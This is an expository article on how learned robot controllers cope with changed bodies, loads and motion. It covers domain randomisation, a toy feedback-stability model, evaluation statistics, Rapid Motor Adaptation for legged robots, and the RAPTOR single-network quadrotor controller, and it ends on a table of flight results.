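# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned controllers when the robot's embodiment or motion changes

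## What changes when a controller meets a new body

A robot controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands, often many times a second. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand, using equations for one particular machine. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, now usually a neural network, whose parameters are set by training, either through practice in simulation or from recordings of someone doing the task. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a policy works in conditions that differ from those of its training. The robot's body or motion may change, for example when it carries a load, loses a leg or rides on a moving platform, or the policy may be used on a different robot.

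Researchers call a robot's physical make-up its embodiment. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) uses the word broadly, to cover everything from sensors and joints to the low-level software that drives the motors. On its account, two robots of the same model differ in embodiment because of manufacturing tolerances and calibration, and a single robot's embodiment changes over a year as actuators wear and sensors drift. Strictly speaking, then, no policy runs on the exact body it trained on, so what matters is how large the difference is and in which respect.

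### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, a simulator computes what the robot does next, and a reward function scores the step, for instance by how closely the robot's speed matches the commanded speed. The training algorithm adjusts the policy network to raise the expected total reward. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source robot learning library, gives this total as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(t)], where π is the policy, r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that gives earlier rewards more weight when it is below one. A legged robot falls many times before it learns to walk, so training usually happens in simulation. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a single graphics card ran 4,096 simulated environments at once to train a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot.

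No simulator matches the real machine. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated robot's mass, friction and motor strength within ranges that they hope contain the real values. Choosing the ranges is partly guesswork. The Go1 project varied body mass, starting pose and several other quantities by 5 to 20 per cent, but had serious trouble transferring its controller from simulation to the real robot until it added a small neural network that reproduced the motors' response. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a project on humanoid walking, varied joint properties by 50 per cent either way and did not use a motor model. For a wheeled two-legged robot, *CTBC* (2025) lists payloads from −0.5 to 2 kg, friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.6 and command delays of up to 20 milliseconds.

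Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, typically of a person steering a robot arm by remote control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents its simplest form, behaviour cloning, as ordinary regression. The designer collects expert demonstrations, chooses a network and an error measure, and fits the network until its actions match the expert's. This avoids having to design a reward or run a half-trained policy on expensive hardware. But the policy has examples only of situations the demonstrator encountered.

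### What the closed loop adds to prediction

A policy runs in a closed loop, in which its output moves the robot and the robot's movement changes the next input. An error can therefore affect later inputs, whereas a network that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. This feedback can let the policy correct its errors, but it can also make them compound.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard account of how imitation learning fails. An early mistake puts the robot in a state that the demonstrations hardly cover, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. However, each new observation includes the result of the last mistake, so the policy can correct it if it has learned a sensible action for the new state.

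Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a running robot's inputs are correlated over time. An autonomous car, for example, will probably meet one kind of weather on a given trip, although its training data shuffled together the weather of many trips. Similarly, a robot with a load carries it at every step, so the errors the load causes push in a consistent direction and do not average out as they might across a shuffled test set.

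A good score on recorded data is weak evidence of how well a policy will run. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured how much of an error in the robot's reading of its own position passed through to the policy's output on fixed inputs, then ran the policies in closed loop with a persistent reading error of 10 mm. Of 15 comparable policies, 8 followed the false reading fully and 7 followed it partly. None kept the protection it had shown on fixed inputs, though statistical uncertainty leaves open the possibility that one did. The paper also tested 16 diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise from a random starting point. Those that looked most resistant to reading errors on fixed inputs had the lowest success in operation, even when the readings were perfect (rank correlation 0.93).

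In imitation learning, policies often work better when they don't observe the world at every step. Many arm policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot partly executes before the policy takes a new observation. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares chunks of about two dozen actions with policies that choose a new action at every step, and on its tasks the step-by-step policies fail almost completely. Compounding error explains only some of this gap, since a step-by-step policy with random delays did well, though not as well as chunking. The demonstrations seem to explain another part, because human actions depend on what the person was doing a moment ago, and a policy that receives only the current state cannot reproduce that. When the experimenters altered the data so that each action depended on the current state alone, the gap shrank. Chunking has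 a drawback when the body changes, however, because nothing corrects the resulting mismatch while the robot executes a chunk.

### How much change plain feedback absorbs

A one-line model is enough to show the size of the effect. Let x be a robot's lean away from upright, in degrees, and let u be the motor command:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + b·u(t)

Left alone, the lean grows by 10 per cent per step. The number b is how far one unit of command moves the body. A heavy load or a weak motor makes b small, and a light body or a strong motor makes it large. (On a real robot the load would change the 1.1 as well.) Suppose an engineer designs the controller u = −0.6·x for a robot with b = 1. Substituting it into the model gives

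x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6b)·x(t)

so at b = 1 the lean halves at every step. For other values of b the lean still dies away as long as the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means for b between about 0.17 and 3.5. Below the lower limit the correction is too weak to beat the 10 per cent growth. Above the upper one it overshoots, and each swing is larger than the last. The controller has no memory and no estimate of b, yet it survives a motor with a fifth of the design strength and another with three times that strength.

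An open-loop controller, by contrast, plays back precomputed commands without measuring the lean. For a starting lean of one degree, the engineer could compute the commands that work at b = 1, namely −0.6, −0.3, −0.15 and so on. The lean at step t is then (1 − b)·1.1ᵗ + b·0.5ᵗ, and the first term grows without limit unless b is exactly 1. With b = 0.9, only 10 per cent off, the lean passes 11 degrees by step 50.

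If the command arrives one step late, then u(t) = −0.6·x(t−1). Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − 1.1z + 0.6b = 0, and the lean dies away only if both roots have magnitude less than one. The lower limit on b does not change. Above b ≈ 0.5, the roots form a complex pair of magnitude √(0.6b), which reaches one at b ≈ 1.67. This new upper limit cuts the tolerated range of b by more than half.

| b | Factor per step, no delay | Size of larger root, one step of delay |
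|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 (falls) | 1.04 (falls) |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.10 (falls) |
| 3 | −0.70 | 1.34 (falls) |
| 4 | −1.30 (falls) | 1.55 (falls) |

At b = 2, the undelayed robot recovers faster than the robot the engineer designed the controller for, while the delayed robot tips over. This is a good reason to include delay in domain randomisation. *Loco-Loco-RL* uses a maximum delay of one control cycle.

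A robot can also be mathematically stable and still fall over. Suppose a steady wind adds one degree of lean per step. The lean then settles at 1/(0.6b − 0.1) degrees, which is 2 degrees at b = 1 and 50 degrees at b = 0.2. In practice, the second robot would fall.

Classical control theory and applied work give margins of similar size. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) reports that the linear quadratic regulator, a standard recipe for computing feedback gains, stays stable for any motor gain above half its design value, with no upper limit. That result assumes continuous time. Guarantees are generally weaker for controllers that act in discrete steps, and they disappear once the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. *Interaction Dynamics Modeling and Predictive Control for Safe Steerable Catheter–Tissue Interaction*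 (2026) uses a simplified linear model of a catheter that closely resembles the toy model. A fixed-gain controller that updates its command every 2 milliseconds keeps the catheter model stable until the inertia drops to about 0.29 of its design value.

### Changes in dynamics, structure, observation and motion

The toy model has one number that can change. On a real robot, it helps to sort changes by where they enter the control loop. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) usefully distinguishes changes to what the policy receives from changes to what an expert would do. For example, a new camera position alters only the image, a hidden change in an object's weight alters only the right action, and a new arm or gripper alters both.

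A change in dynamics, such as a heavier load, less friction or a weak battery, alters what an action does while the sensors and motors stay the same. A camera image may not show the change, but a policy with some memory can still detect it from the mismatch between recent commands and the body's response. This is called implicit system identification. Research benchmarks have tended to neglect this kind of change. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 29 varied the observations and 19 the dynamics, but only one varied the dynamics alone. Their explanation is that redrawing a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

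The central difficulty with structural changes, according to *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), is that robots differ in how many joints they have and how these connect, so their observations and actions have different sizes. A plain network with twelve outputs has no output for a thirteenth motor. One way around this is to give the policy an embodiment descriptor, a numerical description of the body, as an extra input. When a robot loses a limb, the network still has the right number of outputs, but some of them no longer do anything.

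Changes of observation leave the physics alone, but they are often the most harmful changes for arm policies that run on camera images. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies built on a pretrained vision-language model that map images and an instruction to robot actions. Modest changes, such as to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting pose, cut success from 95 per cent to below 30. A newer model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is barely affected by rephrased instructions on the same benchmark. Its success rate falls by about 21 points when objects move, and by almost 79 points, to 9.8 per cent, when the camera is displaced. On a real arm, Gao and colleagues found that purely visual changes did less harm than changes that called for new behaviour, except for changes of viewpoint. Training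 on a much larger collection of robot data did not significantly help with viewpoint changes.

Swapping one robot arm for another usually changes several things at once. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) divides the gap between two single-arm robots into camera viewpoint, the shape of the arm and its end effector (the gripper or hand), and general appearance. A policy that fails on a new arm may therefore have failed because the camera viewpoint changed.

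Changes of motion occur when something that stood still in training now moves, such as the base under the arm or the camera watching it. A moving camera shifts everything in the image, not just the robot and the objects, so the controller must work out again at every step how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a policy whose real-world demonstrations came from five fixed camera placements kept working while a person carried the camera by hand. A moving base is harder still because its accelerations also shake the arm, which changes the dynamics as well as the view.

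### What "out of distribution" can mean

Sinha and colleagues note that "out-of-distribution" has no generally agreed definition and that authors often leave their meaning implicit. Authors use the term in at least three senses, and the toy model illustrates how they differ. Suppose the engineer chose the gain of 0.6 by testing it on simulated robots with no delay and with b drawn at random between 0.5 and 2.

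A robot with b = 1.3 is a new sample from the training generator. The engineer never tried that exact value, but values on both sides of it worked. Many papers accurately call such a robot "unseen", but it is an easy test of generalisation.

A robot with b = 3 is outside the training range, and the engineer's tests give no evidence that it will work, but it happens to. A robot with b = 1.8 and a delay of one step falls over, with its lean growing by about 4 per cent per step. Its b is well inside the range, but training never included delays. Distance from the training data, measured only along the quantities varied in training, would have wrongly ranked the first robot as more likely to fail than the second.

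Kirk and colleagues add a case between a new sample and a value beyond the training range. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and separately varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in an unfamiliar combination. In their rough ordering of difficulty, values between the training values are easiest, values past the end of a numerical range are harder, and a new category on an axis with no numerical order, such as a new type of object, is hardest. For the harder cases, they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed without additions such as adaptation while the policy runs or built-in assumptions about the variation.

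In a zero-shot test, the policy runs on a new robot or condition with no retraining and no demonstrations from it, though a policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within the episode. Few-shot adaptation, the setting of *Data Analogies*, allows a little data from the new robot. Ai and colleagues want authors to report which of these applies. They also point out an easily missed case, in which the policy has already trained on the "new" robot doing other tasks. Only the pairing of robot and task is new in that case, and the policy may already have learned how that body responds.

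### What the usual scores hide

Success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) calls it the dominant measure in the field but says papers commonly report it with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. With ten runs, a measured rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 30 points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing a policy with a 60 per cent success rate from one with a 70 per cent rate takes roughly 356 independent runs of each. Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could be as low as 83 per cent.

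According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the sample size for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects tested, however many times the robot grasps each one. The same reasoning applies to bodies, so a thousand runs on two unfamiliar robots give a sample size of two for a claim about unfamiliar robots in general.

For walking robots, time to fall and normalised distance are common alternatives. Time to fall is how long the robot stays up, usually capped at the length of the episode. A robot that stands still gets the maximum score, as does one that nearly falls but reaches the cap. Normalised distance is how far the robot travels divided by a reference, such as the distance the command called for. A robot that stands still scores zero, but one that walks half the course and falls can score the same as one that limps along at half speed, and an average over many bodies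 can hide a few that never moved. Both measures have the advantage of being graded. In one comparison that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites, establishing a difference between policies took 80 trials with a pass-or-fail score and 18 with a continuous one.

The reference is often a specialist policy trained on the robot under test. Its score estimates what is achievable on that body, but a specialist trained too briefly sets a low reference that makes any generalist look good. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar problem with the generalisation gap, the difference between a policy's scores in training and test conditions, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. A ratio or gap therefore needs the absolute scores alongside it.

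## A walking robot under loads and on floors it did not train for: RMA

Domain randomisation gives a robot one policy for every load and floor in the training range, and that policy tends to be cautious. A robot could do better if it measured its conditions first, but it has no time to do so as it steps onto loose rock. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *RMA* that an earlier learning method needed four to eight minutes of walking data in each new setting. Their own method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, adjusts in under a second using only the robot's joint, tilt and foot-contact sensors. They ran it on the Unitree A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg and has 12 motors.

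### Two phases of training

In simulation, the conditions are known exactly. RMA describes them with a list of 17 numbers, e: the mass and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each motor (twelve), the friction of the ground and the local terrain height. A small network μ, the encoder, compresses the list into a code z of eight numbers. The base policy π receives this code together with its own previous action and the robot's state s, which consists of 30 sensor readings. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback controller turns the angles into motor torques:

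z(t) = μ(e(t))

a(t) = π(s(t), a(t−1), z(t))

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the policy earn reward. The reward favours forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and penalises wasted work, hard footfalls and slipping. With full penalties from the start, the robot learned to stay in place, so the designers increased them gradually. This first phase of training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop machine.

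A real robot has no access to e. In the second phase, a third network φ, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ(t) = φ(s(t−50), …, s(t−1), a(t−50), …, a(t−1))

The module estimates z from the mismatch between commanded and actual joint angles, which depends on the load, the motors and the floor. In training, the simulator supplies the true z, and the algorithm reduces the squared difference between the estimate, ẑ, and z.

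Compounding error is a risk here too. If the base policy used the true code while walking, the recordings would contain few of the stumbles that the module's errors cause. RMA therefore has the robot walk using the module's estimates, which are random at first, while the simulator labels each moment with the true code. This second phase of training took three hours.

On the robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second and uses the latest estimate from the module, which runs about 10 times a second. Loads and floors change slowly compared with the motion of a leg, so an estimate that is a tenth of a second old is usually good enough. Running the module at this slower rate let RMA work on the A1's modest computer.

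### Why the code need not be physically correct

The one-line model of a leaning robot, x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + b·u(t), shows why this works. One step of history is enough to recover b, the effect of one unit of command:

b = (x(t+1) − 1.1·x(t)) / u(t)

If a lean of 1 degree and a command of −0.6 lead to a lean of 0.8 degrees, then b is 0.5. The controller can use u = −0.6·x/b, which halves the lean at every step whatever the value of b.

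Suppose that b is motor strength divided by mass. A robot with strength 1 and mass 2 then behaves exactly like one with strength 2 and mass 4, so a controller cannot distinguish them from any history and does not need to. Training a network to output strength and mass separately penalises it for errors that no amount of data could remove. A code that held only the ratio would avoid this problem. Kumar and colleagues make the same argument for their eight numbers, which have to lead to the right action but need not match any physical quantity.

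The designers still chose the 17 numbers that the code represents, which explains why later papers classify RMA in different ways. The overview *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) groups it with the implicit methods because the code has no physical units. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) compares it to indirect adaptive control, in which a controller estimates preselected parameters and then acts on them.

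### The simulated test

The simulated test went only slightly beyond the training ranges.

| Quantity | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Payload (kg) | 0–6 | 0–7 |
| Friction coefficient | 0.05–4.5 | 0.04–6.0 |
| Motor strength (1 = nominal) | 0.90–1.10 | 0.88–1.22 |
| Stiffness gain of the joint controller | 50–60 | 45–65 |
| Damping gain of the joint controller | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Chance per step that conditions change | 0.004 | 0.01 |

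If the draws were uniform, six payloads in seven fell inside the training range. Raising the maximum friction coefficient from 4.5 to 6 can hardly matter either, since rubber on concrete has a coefficient of about 1 and a foot already grips at 4.5. The more frequent changes in conditions, shown in the last row, may be the hardest part of the test. At 100 steps a second, conditions changed about once a second on average, compared with once every two and a half seconds in training, and the module takes half a second to fill its history with fresh data.

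| Policy | Knowledge of the conditions | Success (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | True code | 76.2 | 1.35 |
| RMA | Code estimated from history | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation alone | None | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Explicit identification | Physical parameters estimated from history | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| RMA with the module off | No running estimate | 52.1 | 1.15 |
| Offline optimisation of the code | 40,000 steps of practice in the test setting | 41.7 | 0.95 |

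Each figure averages three separately trained policies over 1,000 episodes each. The expert, which was given the true code, had a success rate 13.8 points higher than domain randomisation alone, and RMA's was 11.1 points higher. The expert still failed in almost a quarter of episodes, so a better estimate of the code would not have prevented most of RMA's failures.

The lower rows show that a policy that relies on an estimate can do worse than one that doesn't. With its adaptation module off, RMA's base policy did ten points worse than a policy that had never received a code. Explicit identification also did worse than domain randomisation. Kumar and colleagues conclude from this that estimating the physical parameters is difficult and unnecessary. The offline method was bound to struggle because the test changed the conditions every second.

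### On the real robot

In physical tests, the A1 carried up to 12 kg, which was equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest training load, with what the paper calls "a high success rate". Its legs were supporting 24 kg in total, a third more than the training maximum of 18 kg. The manufacturer's controller, rated for a 5 kg payload, began to degrade at 8 kg. With the adaptation module off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it didn't move forward, so time to fall alone would have overstated its performance.

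The robot stepped down 15 cm in 80 per cent of trials and crossed a foam mattress every time. Outdoors, it descended the stairs of a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials and walked through sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure. Training had included no stairs, vegetation or soft ground, so these were new kinds of terrain, not just more extreme values of something varied in training. The robot also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90 per cent of runs. The oily floor may well have been within the training range, however, because the simulator had used friction coefficients down to 0.05.

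In recordings from single runs, the code changed when conditions did. When the robot slipped on the oil, two of the code's eight numbers shifted and stayed that way while the floor was slippery. When someone threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back, its body dipped and then recovered, and two other numbers jumped. In both cases the gait's rhythm returned roughly to normal, with higher torque at the knee.

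Each method got five trials in each indoor setup, or two if it failed badly, to spare the hardware. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent. A more serious weakness is that the policy trained by domain randomisation alone never ran on the real robot. The only learned competitor on hardware was RMA with its adaptation module off, which had already done worse than the domain-randomised policy in simulation. The tests therefore show that RMA's base policy needs its module, but not that adaptation beats domain randomisation on hardware.

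### Loads far outside the training range

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, provide a better comparison, though in simulation. They trained their own version of RMA and a plain policy on flat ground, with the same randomisation and at most 3 kg of added mass. The robot, a DeepRobotics Lite3, weighs about 11 kg. They tested on flat ground and four unfamiliar terrains, and counted a run as a success if the robot travelled 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling.

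With 8.4 kg added, nearly three times the heaviest training load, the plain policy succeeded in 1 per cent of runs and RMA in 84.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that adaptation helps. With 11.2 kg added, about the robot's own weight, the plain policy never succeeded and RMA succeeded in 36.4 per cent of runs. Yang and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method, so small differences would mean little, but the differences at both loads are large.

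Their own method, CARO, reached 87.4 and 64.5 per cent at the same two loads. It replaces the learned estimate with a calculated one. A rigid-body model of the robot, with the trunk treated as fixed, is used to calculate the torque each joint should need for its observed motion. The policy receives the difference between this and the commanded torque as an extra input. A heavy load changes this difference even if training included no load that heavy, whereas a learned encoder has no comparable rule outside its training data. RMA still did better on rough slopes, with 74 per cent against CARO's 65.

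### Repairing an imperfect estimate

RMA's base policy trains on perfect codes but runs on estimated ones. The mismatch did little harm on the A1 but far more on Cassie, a two-legged robot. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022), the module could not fully recover the code from two seconds of body-sensor history. The paper's solution, A-RMA, added a third training phase that froze the module and retrained the base policy on its imperfect estimates. This raised the mean time to fall in simulation, capped at 20 seconds, from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, close to the 14.2 seconds with privileged information. Freezing the code after its first estimate cut the time to 7.1 seconds, so continual updating helped the robot stay up. These averages come from only ten episodes.

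In *Beyond Robustness*, Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025) apply this repair to a harder problem, a load that slides or rolls on the back of a Unitree Go2. They train the encoder and the history-based student at the same time and add a separate estimator for the load's position, velocity, mass and friction. Because the student's code never quite matches the encoder's, they then improve the student with further reinforcement learning.

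Their load estimator is explicit, which goes against RMA's finding that physical estimates do poorly. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* challenges that finding more directly. Its module estimates physical quantities, such as trunk mass and joint limits, within 0.4 seconds. In simulation, the explicit version and a version with a learned code both performed almost as well as a policy given the true values. The results probably differ because a stiff joint and a heavy trunk have quite different effects, whereas RMA's explicit estimator had to separate twelve motor strengths from load, friction and terrain.

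On a real Go2 carrying a 5 kg payload, the explicit version succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the same policy without adaptation succeeded in none. The payload was within the training range, and the unadapted policy received a fixed description of an unloaded robot. As with RMA, the hardware test did not include a policy trained from the start to work without an estimate.

### Whether the module has to be separate

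Kumar and colleagues tried a single policy that took the whole history as input. They reported unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation, and the A1's computer could run the policy only 10 times a second.

The 2024 study of bipedal locomotion found the reverse on Cassie. In simulation, a history encoder and policy trained together performed about as well as an expert with privileged information. RMA failed to learn running. When commanded to walk in place on the real robot, RMA walked forward at speed, while the jointly trained policy stayed almost where it was. The results may conflict because of how the policies received recent readings. A policy given an encoded two-second history did no better than one given a tenth of a second of history until it also received the last four steps directly. Encoding seems to blur the most recent readings, which matter most for balance. RMA's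 failed single policy may have had the same problem.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, also use no separate module at run time. Their policy has a recurrent memory. They train an extra output to predict the robot's next state and the nearby terrain from that memory, then remove that output before deployment. On a simulated humanoid, the *SleepWalking* policy reached an average terrain level of 5.54 on a scale of increasing difficulty, against 4.82 for a policy that received explicit estimates, but followed the commanded speed less closely. Removing all the prediction targets clearly hurt performance, so privileged information was still useful in training. The comparison did not include two-phase methods such as RMA.

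*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation* supports the other side, since both of its modular versions generally beat a policy that mapped history directly to action. But such policies often need several seconds of history, so a short window may have limited this one's performance. The useful length varies widely between tasks. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), adding a single past observation gave most of the benefit, while LocoFormer, a walking policy for damaged and unfamiliar robots, relies on a much longer memory.

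Current practice is just as mixed. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) keeps RMA's two phases and frozen policy, but trains the history encoder to reproduce the teacher's actions. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) puts teacher and student in one network and trains them in a single phase. A separate module no longer looks necessary for good walking, but it remains useful where engineers want an estimate they can inspect, as Pan and colleagues concede.

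All these methods assume that recent history is enough to work out what has changed. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is not enough under severe disturbances, and go back to collecting data. They run several versions of the policy on a two-legged robot in the new conditions, train a dynamics model on the recordings, and continue training the policy inside that model. The tests included a payload of 80 per cent of the robot's weight and an oiled floor. This method gives up the immediate response that RMA was built for, and the original policy must be able to keep the robot upright while it gathers the data.

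## One small network for ten different quadrotors: RAPTOR

A walking robot can stand still while its controller gathers data, but a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, has to keep flying. If the propellers stop pushing, it falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, less time than RMA's adaptation module needs to fill its history. All four propellers push along the same axis of the frame, so the craft has to tilt before it can move sideways. A change in motor power first alters how fast the craft rotates, then its tilt, then its sideways speed, and finally its position. By the time a wrong command shows up as a position error, the craft may already be tilting badly.

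Conventional flight software uses several controllers. *VLN on the Fly* (2026), which describes a navigation system for drones, lists one each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, all tuned to the craft's mass, inertia and motors. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, *Science Robotics*, 2026) replaces all of them with one neural network of 2,084 parameters that outputs the four motor commands directly. RMA's policy outputs joint angles, and a simple feedback controller below it absorbs some of the differences between motors. RAPTOR has no such layer, and the craft it flies differ from each other far more than a robot dog carrying a load differs from the same dog without one.

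### Why one memoryless policy has to be cautious

Quadrotors differ in their thrust-to-weight ratio, which is maximum thrust divided by weight. A quadrotor with a ratio of 2 hovers at half of full thrust, and one with a ratio of 5 hovers at a fifth. Suppose a policy without memory commands 35 per cent thrust at the target height, adding 30 percentage points for each metre below it and subtracting 30 for each metre above. The less powerful quadrotor settles half a metre below the target, and the more powerful one settles half a metre above it. A larger correction per metre would shrink both errors, but it would also make the more powerful quadrotor more likely to overshoot.

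The toy model of a leaning robot, in which b is the effect of one unit of command, quantifies the compromise. Suppose one craft has b = 0.2 and another has b = 2. A controller matched to either craft can halve its lean at every step. A shared controller u = −k·x multiplies the lean by 1.1 − b·k at every step, so k has to be above 0.5 to hold the weak craft up and below 1.05 to keep the strong one's swings from growing. The best choice is k = 1. Both craft then lose only 10 per cent of their lean per step, and the strong one also tips to the opposite side each time. If the two values of b differed by a factor of more than 21, no k would work for both.

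Eschmann and colleagues make the same argument about domain randomisation. When a state is dangerous for some of the training quadrotors, a memoryless policy has to take the action that saves those quadrotors, even if it is flying one agile enough to carry on with the task.

*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of performance on two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch. A memoryless network trained over a range of parameters that covered both craft flew each of them around a figure-eight of gates. On each craft, it was about 10 per cent slower on average than the fastest reliable specialist (6.4 against 7.1 metres per second, and 7.8 against 8.7). In simulation, the specialists crashed on the other craft in almost every run. Specialists trained without any randomisation scored highest in simulation, but on the real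 craft they passed only 5 to 13 gates before losing the track.

In the same study, giving the network up to three past states or actions as extra input brought no clear improvement, although memory should recover some of this lost performance. Adding the quadrotor's true parameters didn't clearly help either. A network that receives those parameters doesn't have to infer them, so the problem was probably the training. Ferede and colleagues also suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result.

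### A thousand teachers and one student

RAPTOR's training starts with 1,000 simulated quadrotors, with masses from 20 g to 5 kg and thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5. The method draws a few quantities at random and calculates the rest, because drawing every property independently would produce impossible machines, such as a 20 g craft with metre-long arms. Arm length is calculated from mass, with some variation, and inertia from thrust, arm length and a randomly drawn ratio of torque to inertia. The motors' response times range from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds when speeding up and from 0.03 to 0.3 seconds when slowing down. Every craft is flat, with four identical motors in a symmetric X.

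Reinforcement learning then trains a separate teacher for each quadrotor. Because each teacher flies only one quadrotor, it doesn't need memory to work out which one it is flying. It also receives the true motor speeds, which most real quadrotors cannot measure. All 1,000 training runs produced good policies with the same random seed and no adjustments for individual quadrotors. Each run took 31 minutes on one processor core, and the whole set took about 34 hours on a laptop. The team had first tried using reinforcement learning to train a single policy with memory on all the quadrotors at once, but saw no sign that it would converge.

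Distillation trains one student to imitate the thousand teachers. Each of the 1,000 training rounds includes ten flights of every simulated craft, each lasting up to five seconds. The teachers fly in the first 10 rounds and the student flies in the rest, so that the recordings contain the student's own mistakes, much as in RMA's second phase. At each moment of the student's flights, the craft's own teacher calculates the command it would have given, and the algorithm reduces the squared difference between that command and the student's. This stage took 1.9 hours.

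Nobody gives the student a description of the craft. It has a recurrent memory h, a set of 16 numbers that it updates at every step:

h(t) = g(o(t), a(t−1), h(t−1))

a(t) = f(h(t))

Here o(t) contains the quadrotor's position and velocity relative to the target, its orientation and its rotation rate, and a(t−1) contains the four motor commands from the previous time step.

The student needs this memory because it is trained to minimise the squared error. When several teachers would give different commands, their average minimises the expected squared error, with each teacher weighted by how likely its craft is given the history so far. In the toy model, the teachers for b = 0.2 and b = 2 would command −3x and −0.3x. Their average, −1.65x, would more than double the strong craft's lean in one step. A student with memory could work out b from the craft's response and give the right command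 at the next step, but one without memory would keep giving the average until the craft crashed.

The number of teachers made little difference to how long the craft stayed within the flight limits. On seven simulated quadrotors that were not among the 1,000, students trained with between 16 and 1,000 teachers lasted an average of about 471 to 476 steps out of a possible 500. Eschmann and colleagues kept all 1,000 teachers because training only has to be done once. But they call episode length an imperfect measure, since it does not show how closely the craft follows its target, and extra teachers may have helped with that.

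Network size mattered more, with the same score ranging from roughly 400 to 480 steps as the memory grew from 4 numbers to 64. The team settled on 16 because a larger network uses more computing power throughout every flight. At that size, the policy uses less than a tenth of the processing power of the weakest flight computer they used.

### Ten real quadrotors

Eschmann and colleagues flew the same network on ten real quadrotors. They class nine as within the training distribution, though the network had not seen those particular craft in training. The tenth has a flexible frame, whereas every training craft was rigid. Each quadrotor flew five loops of a figure-eight about two metres wide, with a top speed of roughly 1 metre per second in the slow version and 2 in the fast one. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the target position, along with the results for Flightmare,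 a simulated craft far outside the training range.

| Quadrotor | Weight | Thrust-to-weight ratio | Error, 10 s loop (m) | Error, 5.5 s loop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 32 g | not given | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Crazyflie | 35 g | 1.75 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| M5StampFly | 38 g | not given | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Meteor75 Pro | 40 g | not given | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Crazyflie Brushless | 42 g | not given | 0.08 | 0.17 |
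| Pavo20 | 92 g | not given | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SavageBee Pusher | 155 g | not given | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ARPL | 801 g | 3.9 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| x500 | from 1.2 kg | 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Soft (flexible frame) | 948 g | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Flightmare (simulated) | 730 g | 12 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

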